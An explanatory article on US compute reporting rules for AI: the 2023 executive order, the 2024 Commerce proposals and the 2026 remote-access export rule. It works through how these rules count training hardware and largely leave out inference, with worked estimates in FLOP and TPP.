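# Compute reporting rules for AI and what they leave out about inference

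## Training, inference and the units of computing power

Compute reporting rules are laws and regulations that require companies to tell a government how much computing power ("compute") they own, rent out or use for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments took an interest in compute because it is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, such as data and know-how. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the properties that make compute a reasonable stand-in for what an AI system can do: it can be measured and detected, sellers can withhold it, and few companies make the chips.

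A developer uses compute first to train a model and then to run it, which is called inference. Existing reporting rules focus on hardware and training. They require little information about inference, although it now accounts for a large part of the computing at some of the biggest AI companies.

### Making a model and running it

A language model is a file of numbers called parameters, usually from a few billion to more than a trillion. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. Software has the model predict each next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model, which takes in a question and produces an answer piece by piece while the parameters stay fixed. When a company does this for users, engineers also call it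 serving.

Training and inference make different demands on hardware. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one shared set of parameters and must combine their results at each step before starting the next. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running AI on local devices, puts this traffic at terabytes per second and says it is the reason training stays in central sites with tens of thousands of high-end chips.

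Running a copy of a model takes much less hardware than training it, only enough memory to hold the parameters and enough arithmetic to answer at a tolerable speed. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model of 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes. That fits on two Nvidia H100s, the AI chip most analysts use as a yardstick, which have 80 gigabytes each. At 8 bits per parameter, the model fits on one. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* likewise puts the limit for a single device at about 70 billion parameters. A model of a trillion parameters, even at 8 bits, needs thirteen H100s before counting working memory, which is still far fewer than the thousands used in training. Separate copies also don't need to communicate, so an operator can put them in different buildings or countries. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that growth in this kind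 of computing would make it harder for governments to follow AI by watching the largest data centres.

Training and inference are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because much inference happens during training. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. DeepMind used inference to play 25,000 games between two copies of the current model, searching many moves ahead, and then trained the model to predict the results of that slower search. Language-model developers do something similar when they let a model attempt mathematics or programming problems and train it on the successes. Developers also run their models for their own staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) therefore divides a developer's compute into seven uses, including pre-training (the long first stage, on general text), experiments, internal inference such as coding agents, and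 external deployment. A reporting form with only two categories, "training" and "inference", would leave each company to decide how to classify several of these uses.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, such as 2.5 × 4.1. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that hardware can perform per second. For 16-bit numbers, the H100's peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or nearly a thousand trillion.

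A chip's peak rate depends on the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. US export rules account for this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 whether calculated as 989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8.

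Chips in use fall well short of their peak, mainly because they spend time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak and slower connections. They assume less for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage described above, because it consists largely of inference, which runs at lower utilisation. Their article gives 5 to 20 per cent for this stage in the text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. Inference has lower utilisation because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory to write each word, and then does very little arithmetic with each parameter. Operators raise utilisation somewhat by handling many users' requests in the same pass.

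A chip-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, whatever it computes. An H100 at 30 per cent utilisation performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time, for which Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00. Cloud companies bill by such hours, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, found that they already record what hardware each customer had and for how long. To get from operations to chip-hours one divides:

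chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

The last unit, the token, applies to the model rather than the chip. A token is a small piece of text, either a short word or part of one, in which a language model reads and writes. A thousand English words make roughly 1,300 tokens. The token is also a unit of sale, and many customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pay by the token, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) explains.

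### From tokens to operations

Two approximations connect the size of a model to the computing it needs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in for each token. Training includes these two operations, but also requires working out how much each parameter contributed to the error. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, which brings the total to about six.

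Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the first rule. At 30 per cent utilisation, that is 5.9 million chip-hours, or more than 670 years on a single H100 and about 25 days on ten thousand. This is why training runs need so many chips at once. Generating a 500-token answer with the same model takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, excluding the computation needed to process the question. One chip can do this in about a second and a half at only 5 per cent utilisation.

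Ninety billion such answers would take as much computing power as the training run. OpenAI serves around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and a service of that size would reach that total after about ninety answers per user.

Both rules are inaccurate in some known cases, including long contexts. Most models compare each new token with all the earlier ones, and the rules leave out this work. For a model of 70 billion parameters with 80 layers and an internal width of 8,192 (a typical shape), the comparison adds about 2 per cent to the computing needed for a token with a thousand others before it. With about 53,000 tokens before it, the computing doubles. An agent working through a large body of code can go well beyond that, so it may use several times as much computing as the simple rule predicts. Some newer designs restrict the comparison,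 which reduces the error but makes it no easier to estimate from outside.

Mixture-of-experts models are the other common source of error. Such a model keeps many of its parameters in separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Both rules should use only the active parameters, meaning those a token passes through. If a model has a trillion parameters and 50 billion are active, a token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, and using the full trillion gives an answer twenty times too high. Memory depends on the total, because the chips have to hold every parameter. An outsider who knows only a model's total parameter count can therefore estimate how many chips a copy occupies, but not how much computing it does.

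### Capacity, training compute and inference use

People often say "compute" for three different quantities.

Installed capacity is the peak rate at which the hardware in place could compute, whether the chips are busy or idle. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, expresses it in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines by peak 8-bit rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. For OpenAI, the institute's median estimate is 1.74 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI publishes that figure as an estimate of compute "use", but derives it from the electrical power of the data centres that OpenAI rents, so it measures capacity. A second method, based on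 OpenAI's cloud spending, gives nearly the same result for 2025 (1.64 million) but a rather different one for 2024 (506,000 against 384,000).

Peak rates are also an imperfect guide to how much inference a set of chips can handle, because inference depends heavily on memory. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

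Training compute is the total number of operations used in one training job, such as the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example above. Legal thresholds for models usually use this quantity, as with the 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 US executive order. It leaves out the rest of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute, which can be much larger. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6 per cent of spending on R&D compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and unreleased models.

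Inference use is the computation an operator used to run models over a period, along with which models ran and for whom. If a company processes two trillion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model in a month, its inference use for that month is 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Neither the company's chip count nor the model's training total shows this number.

Inference compute is worth measuring because it limits how much work AI systems can do. Every token requires a minimum amount of arithmetic, so the computation spent on running a model limits how many copies can run at once and how fast they work. More copies means slower ones: a million tokens per second can be 20,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each, or 10,000 writing 100. Ord calls the number of copies a key parameter for AI governance because it determines how large an effect a new model can have on the day it is ready. He cites an estimate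 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run "millions" of copies. Ord adds that the number falls if each task takes more computing. A model that needs a hundred times as much inference per task can do only a hundredth as many tasks with the same computing power.

### How AI computing divides at present

No official statistics separate training from inference, so the evidence comes from company accounts, press reports and market estimates. The best recent figures cover individual developers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D had taken the larger share the year before. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates the shares for Anthropic from that filing. The analyst firm Futurum Group (2026) estimates spending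 across a whole market segment, which it calls "AI platforms infrastructure".

| Who | Period | Inference share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 50% | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about 40% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, paying customers only | first half of 2026 | at most 27% | Tom's Hardware, from the filing |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | about 21% | Epoch AI, from listing documents |
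| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | about 5% | Epoch AI, from listing documents |
| AI platforms infrastructure | 2025 | about 59% | Futurum Group |

The Anthropic filing is the most reliable of these sources but the hardest to interpret. The share for paying customers fell from at most 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 per cent a year later, while revenue grew fourteenfold. Free users account for at most another 7 percentage points in the later period. Anthropic counts its own use of Claude as R&D, so an unknown part of the other two-thirds is also inference, and the fall does not show that inference is shrinking at the company. Anthropic also says that customers wanted more than it could supply, which held the serving share down.

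Estimates differ on whether training or inference uses more of AI's total computing power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says training took nearly 70 per cent of AI data-centre capacity until recently, while *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* repeats a reported ratio of one part training to four parts inference. Both papers take their figures from other sources. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) collects older studies of energy use that put inference at 35 to 60 per cent, but those studies predate the mass use of chatbots.

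*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a model's lifetime inference compute generally stays within a factor of ten of its training compute, because a developer can reach the same quality by using more of either. If inference used far less compute than training, the developer could save compute overall by training a smaller model and letting it compute longer on each question. This is a sound reason to expect that neither will become negligible, but a factor of ten in either direction still allows inference to be anywhere from 9 to 91 per cent of the total.

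Even the company figures have large errors. Most of them are shares of spending rather than of operations, and a dollar spent on inference buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on training if utilisation is lower for inference. The figures also depend on which computing is counted as the company's. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's total probably leaves out the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and that including it could increase OpenAI's fleet by as much as a quarter. An increase of that size would change the even split of 2025 to roughly 60 to 40 in favour of inference. The five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI names some likely uses for the rest, including smaller developers, openly published models and the recommendation systems behind social media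 feeds, but does not attempt a full breakdown.

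## What the 2023 executive order and the 2024 Commerce proposal counted

The first American attempt to make AI companies report their compute began with an executive order in October 2023. Under the order, the Commerce Department sent out one survey and proposed a permanent rule, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. Both the order and the proposed rule cover training and hardware in detail but barely cover inference.

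### The order's two duties

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for the national defence.

One reporting duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These models are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers had to report their current and planned training activities, who owned and held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities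 and flaws. They also had to describe how they protected the training process and the parameters from theft or tampering. The information on who held the parameters would show which companies could run a model, but developers did not have to report how much it was run.

Under the other duty, any company, organisation or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, its location and the total computing power available in it. That total measures installed capacity, so the holder would have reported the same figure whether the cluster stood idle all year or served users day and night.

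Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to define which models and clusters these duties covered, and set interim thresholds until it did. A model counted if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and could together in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The links had to connect the machines "transitively", so three machines belonged to one cluster if the first had a fast link to the second and the second to the third.

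The cluster threshold in effect covered hardware that could complete a reportable training run in a few weeks. Hardware with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second takes a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and about 39 days at 30 per cent utilisation. A separate provision, section 4.2(c), dealt with foreign customers who train models on rented American hardware.

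### What the Commerce proposal changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, published its proposed rule in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024. The proposal kept the executive order's main numbers but changed some of the wording around them.

| | Executive order (interim terms) | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
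| Models | total training above 10²⁶ operations | any training run above 10²⁶ operations |
| Biological-sequence models | above 10²³ operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster location | a single data centre | no condition |
| Cluster networking | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster peak, per second | 10²⁰ operations "for training AI" | above 10²⁰ "for AI training, without sparsity" |
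| Reportable event | acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one |

Counting a single run instead of a model's total could matter for models trained in stages. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the order's threshold. Under the proposal, whether the model crosses the threshold depends on whether the stages make up one run, and the definition of a "training run" does not settle this.

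BIS widened the definition of a cluster by dropping the single-site condition, which brought in clusters that span several buildings. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) notes that the proposal also set a higher network speed threshold than the order. This narrowed the definition by leaving out clusters with slower links. The proposal does not specify whether the 300 Gbit/s threshold applies to one link or to all of a machine's links combined. The difference is large for a typical H100 server, which has eight 400 Gbit/s links. The speed condition also suits companies that only serve models. The copies of a model at a serving site work independently, so the site can often use slower connections between its machines and stay outside the definition.

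Under the 2024 proposal, a company that engaged in a reportable activity, or planned to within six months, would have to email BIS by the next quarterly deadline. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an answer. After reporting an activity, the company would have to confirm for seven further quarters that it had nothing new to report before it could stop sending notices. The penalty for failing to comply would be up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown.

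BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Trade groups disputed this in their comments on the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked for annual reports, saying a company would have to coordinate its infrastructure, modelling, testing, business and legal teams to write one, but did not give its own estimate of the hours. But the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* called the cost minimal compared with that of building large models or running clusters. Encode, an advocacy group, thought quarterly reports were too slow, since BIS might learn of a safety problem with a new model two and a half months late.

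### How many chips make 10²⁰ operations per second

Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives a rate of 10²⁰ operations per second as 100 exaflops. Reaching that rate would take about 101,000 H100 chips at their peak 16-bit rate, or about 50,500 at their peak 8-bit rate.

The proposal does not give the bit length to use. A company with 70,000 H100s would be below the threshold if operations are counted at 16 bits and well above it if they are counted at 8 bits. The words "integer or floating-point operations" in both texts do not settle the question, since chips can do either kind of arithmetic at 8 bits. "For AI training" suggests the precision developers use for training. In 2024 that was usually 16 bits, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit arithmetic that year.

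Nvidia advertises double the normal peak rate for calculations with "sparsity", in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. The order did not exclude these higher figures, so a strict reader could have used the H100's 8-bit rate with sparsity and reached the threshold with only about 25,000 chips. The BIS proposal excludes the higher figures by specifying "without sparsity".

Precision has become more important with newer chips. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, so a cluster would need about 44,000 of them to reach 10²⁰ at 16 bits but only 11,000 at 4 bits. BIS already used a measure in its export rules that avoids this problem, total processing performance (TPP), which is the same for a B200 at 4 bits as at 16. A cluster threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would equal 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits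 and would not change with precision.

### What triggers a report

Under the proposal, a company has to notify BIS when it conducts a large training run or acquires, develops or comes into possession of a large cluster, or when it plans to do any of these. Operating a cluster or running a model does not trigger this requirement.

A company that builds a cluster of 120,000 H100s has to notify BIS before the cluster is ready. If it then trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, which takes about a month at 30 per cent utilisation, it has to report that run as well. If it afterwards uses the whole cluster to serve the model to customers, that use isn't on the list of reportable activities, even if it continues for years.

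A less literal reading would keep the cluster on the record for longer. The order covered anyone who "possesses" a cluster, which is a continuing condition, whereas the proposed regulation covers "coming into possession", which happens once. Yet BIS wrote in its explanation of the proposal that companies would keep filing as long as they met the reporting requirements. Several commenters could not tell what this meant for hardware already reported. The Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company must keep reporting the same cluster. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, raised the same problem and proposed that companies just affirm that the cluster was still in operation. But even a quarterly affirmation would show BIS only that the cluster was still running, not whether it was used for training or inference.

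The rule also applies to each cluster separately. A company could own a million H100s in fifty separate sites of 20,000 and report none of them, because each site has a peak of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second even at 8 bits. This arrangement would be poor for a very large training run but reasonable for serving users. Companies could also avoid reporting hardware by owning it through subsidiaries. The proposal covers American companies and their foreign branches, but Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* notes that it does not mention subsidiaries.

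### Inference chips and reinforcement learning

Some companies, including Groq, design chips only for inference. It is unclear whether a cluster of these chips would count, because "for AI training" can mean several things. If the phrase describes the cluster's purpose, an operator could avoid reporting any cluster, whatever its chips, by using it only for inference. If it describes what the hardware can do, a cluster of H100s always counts, while a cluster of inference-only chips never does. The phrase may also only specify which of a chip's advertised rates companies should use.

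The text best supports the reading based on ability. BIS explained that it wanted to know which companies had the hardware necessary to *develop* dual-use foundation models. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes the covered clusters as ones "capable of running these models". That category is much wider, since about a dozen H100s can run a trillion-parameter model, and it does not match the threshold BIS proposed.

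A threshold based on peak arithmetic can also miss chips that are good at inference. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale to China under US export limits, performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it would take about 680,000 of them to reach 10²⁰. But the H20 reads its memory about a fifth faster than the H100, which helps with inference. According to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025), Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that H20s were weaker than H100s for initial training but excelled at generating text, a basic part of reinforcement learning. A cluster can therefore contribute a great deal to training, and even more to serving, with a peak rate far below the threshold.

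Reinforcement learning also complicates the threshold for models. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate the answers it learns from. Whether generating them counts towards the 10²⁶ operations depends on whether one regards it as part of the "process" of learning.

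The difference can decide whether a run is reportable. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters that writes 200 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, of which the developer keeps the best tenth to learn from. By the usual approximations for inference and training, the two parts come to:

writing: 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

learning: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

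The total is 1.04 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold. If only adjusting the parameters counts, the run uses less than a quarter of the reportable amount. The broader reading seems closer to the definition, because the model could not learn in this way without the answers, but it has no obvious limit. Developers also train on conversations with users and on text written by other models, and it would be odd to count a month of ordinary chatbot service as training because some of the conversations later became training data.

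CCIA found the meaning of "training" unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that would not count. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, noted that a model's computing can be calculated in several ways. Both groups recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. A common method would make the totals comparable. However, a developer would still add its inference to its other training operations and report, at most, that the sum was above 10²⁶.

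Inference weakens the threshold in another way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in its comment (MIRI, 2024) that a model can do significantly more with the same training if it uses more compute to answer. Its example was o1, which OpenAI had released the month before. MIRI added that better algorithms halve the training compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate has held for the two years since, performance that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ now, far below the threshold. MIRI still recommended using training compute, with regular updates, until someone finds a better measure.

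### Whether BIS could have asked about inference

BIS could probably have asked about inference, but only after something other than inference had triggered a report. Its questions had to address four topics: training activities, possession of the model's parameters, red-team results, and any other information about the safety and reliability of the models or about activities that raise national security concerns. The proposal added that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. A question about how many copies of a model a company ran, and for whom, could fit under the fourth topic.

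*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) concluded that the wording would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible" powers to gather information. Bullock also thought the legal basis was strong. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain whatever information he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the act, and the act defines national defence to include critical infrastructure. Critics such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that an emergency statute should not be used to require permanent peacetime reporting on matters outside defence production. Even on a fairly narrow view of the act, BIS had an argument for asking about inference. It wanted to ensure that the defence industry had access to advanced models, and access depends on having enough capacity to run them.

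The four topics do not mention computing clusters, so BIS would have needed its open-ended power even to ask for the location and total computing power that the order had required. MIRI proposed a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. Under it, holders would report what proportion of each cluster they used for training, for inference and for work other than AI. MIRI acknowledged that compute providers would first have to find out what their customers were doing. The proposed shares would be an improvement because they would show when a cluster moved from training to serving, but they would not show which models ran, how many tokens they processed or who used them.

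Other comments asked for more detail about hardware. Chaudhry (2024) recommended a national registry of large groups of chips in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He kept the order's original definition, which specified a single site and 100 Gbit/s links. Data centres would report the type, number and combined computing power of their chips. Large domestic cloud customers would have to describe their intended use. Apart from that description, the registry would record only capacity, and its stated purpose was to find clusters that might be used to train dual-use models.

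Companies mostly wanted BIS to ask for less. SIIA urged it to collect only what was critical to national security. Bullock reports that OpenAI asked for "standardized" questions and for limits on how the government could use the answers. Standard questions have some merit even for those who want data on inference, because BIS could not have added up the answers or followed them over time if it had asked companies different things or asked only once. BIS also could not have used these follow-up questions to reach a company that served openly published models from many small clusters, since that company would never have had to file a notice. It would have needed a separate survey under section 705.

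### The January 2024 survey and the end of the order

BIS had already used section 705 to send such a survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The survey was mandatory for companies BIS had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls it a pilot. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* adds that major developers and compute providers responded.

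SIIA's comments discuss BIS questions about performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and the circumstances in which a company would pause development. None of these concerns the volume of inference, but SIIA was suggesting improvements and had no reason to cover the whole questionnaire. Under the Defense Production Act, the government may not publish companies' answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence.

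Bullock expected reporting requirements to last unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. BIS had not finalised its proposal by then, and no final rule appears to have followed, so the quarterly reports never began. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but left section 705 in the statute, which Congress has to renew from time to time. While that authority is in force, an administration could survey AI companies, and ask about inference, without a new act of Congress.

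The Commerce Department has since relied on export controls, which it extended to AI models themselves in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that if BIS also has the power to regulate remote access to models, its jurisdiction could reach a wide range of dealings with foreign users that export controls had not covered.

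## Cloud and remote-access rules: what customers can reach

Many AI companies rent their chips, so a government that knows who owns a cluster does not know who can use it. Two American measures therefore focus on customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report only those training large models, but it never completed the rule. Since November 2026, BIS has required a licence when a data centre abroad gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than a fixed amount of computing power. This requirement also covers customers who only run models, although the limit is based on the chips they can access, not on how they use them.

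### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 executive order covered "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the rental of basic computing on which customers run software they choose. It directed Commerce to make American IaaS providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce defined such models, the order counted any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above its 10²⁰ threshold. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services had to supply the same reports.

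Commerce published its proposal on January 29, 2024. It combined the training reports with a duty to check the identity of foreign cloud customers, which came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, regardless of what the customer was computing. A provider that learned of a covered training run would have 15 days to report it. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of AI chip and the customer's measures for protecting the model's parameters.

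A foreign customer who only ran a model would not have appeared in these reports. Suppose such a customer rents 50,000 H100s for two years to serve a finished model. At 5 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than the training threshold. The provider would have the customer's name and address on file but no training run to report. The proposal covered a rental that began as something else and later turned into training, but it required no similar report when a customer finished training and began serving the model.

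The proposal also counted transactions that "could result" in training a covered model. 50,000 H100s certainly could, so a cautious provider might have reported the rental. But the report would have covered the size and dates of a training run, with no place for the amount of serving. Customers who bought a model's outputs through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's, were further outside the proposal. They do not choose what software runs on the machines, so they are not IaaS customers.

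Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that compute providers should verify customers as banks do, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They pointed out that a seller loses control of a chip once it ships, whereas a provider can limit how much a customer rents and cut off access at any time. They wanted a threshold that would change over time and cover frontier development while exempting everyone else. A threshold chosen for that purpose leaves out most serving. Banks also monitor payments through an account, and the nearest equivalent for a cloud company would be a record of what its customers compute.

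The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. President Trump removed the basis for the training reports when he revoked the 2023 order, but the identity checks were based on a separate order from 2021.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS returned to counting hardware in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on a country's tier, and controlled exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models. Under one exception, a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. According to JD Supra, BIS had to receive notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s), and customers had to tell BIS when they reached their yearly limit.

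These notices would have recorded chips crossing a border, but not who rented them afterwards. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, and it removed the rule from its regulations in November 2026.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them in other countries. A National Law Review article on the history of the controls (2026) links this demand to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed part of the problem in January 2026, when it revised its policy on which chips it would license for sale to China. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, but it does not cover chips already in third countries.

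### The 12 million TPP threshold

BIS announced its rule on those chips on November 15, 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The rule took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). As an interim final rule, it binds companies while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

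The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to prevent the use of certain foreign data centres for "training or running" advanced models. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to covered companies. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the centre does or will do this. Covered companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

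The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the threshold in chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. The National Law Review article gives equivalents for newer hardware, including 334 Nvidia B200 chips, or five racks of 72.

This is a low threshold by the standards of earlier rules. The chips' combined peak is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits, less than a hundredth of the 2024 cluster threshold. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would need about 14 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a reportable training run. They could still run a large chatbot service. At 5 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s running the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier could generate about 535 answers of 500 tokens a second, or 46 million a day.

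Like the 2024 cluster threshold, TPP does not measure memory speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory about 40 per cent faster, so a customer with H200s may be able to serve considerably more users before crossing the threshold.

### Which chips and customers count together

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource over a physical or digital connection. A provider that gives a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three sites, and shifts work among them, supplies a total of 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP, and needs a licence. This approach suits inference much better than the 2024 cluster definition, which left out machines with slower connections.

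If the company instead rents 300 chips from each of three unrelated providers, each provider supplies only 4.7 million TPP. The sites might count as linked if the company balances its workload across them, but each provider would see only its own share. The rule does not create a central record that BIS could use to add up the shares.

It is less clear whether several customers at one site are counted together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s. Katten describes the threshold as computing power supplied to "a" restricted-country company and advises data centres to track it by customer group, which would put each of the ten far below the limit. The wording of WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests adding up what all the covered companies receive, which here would be 15.8 million TPP.

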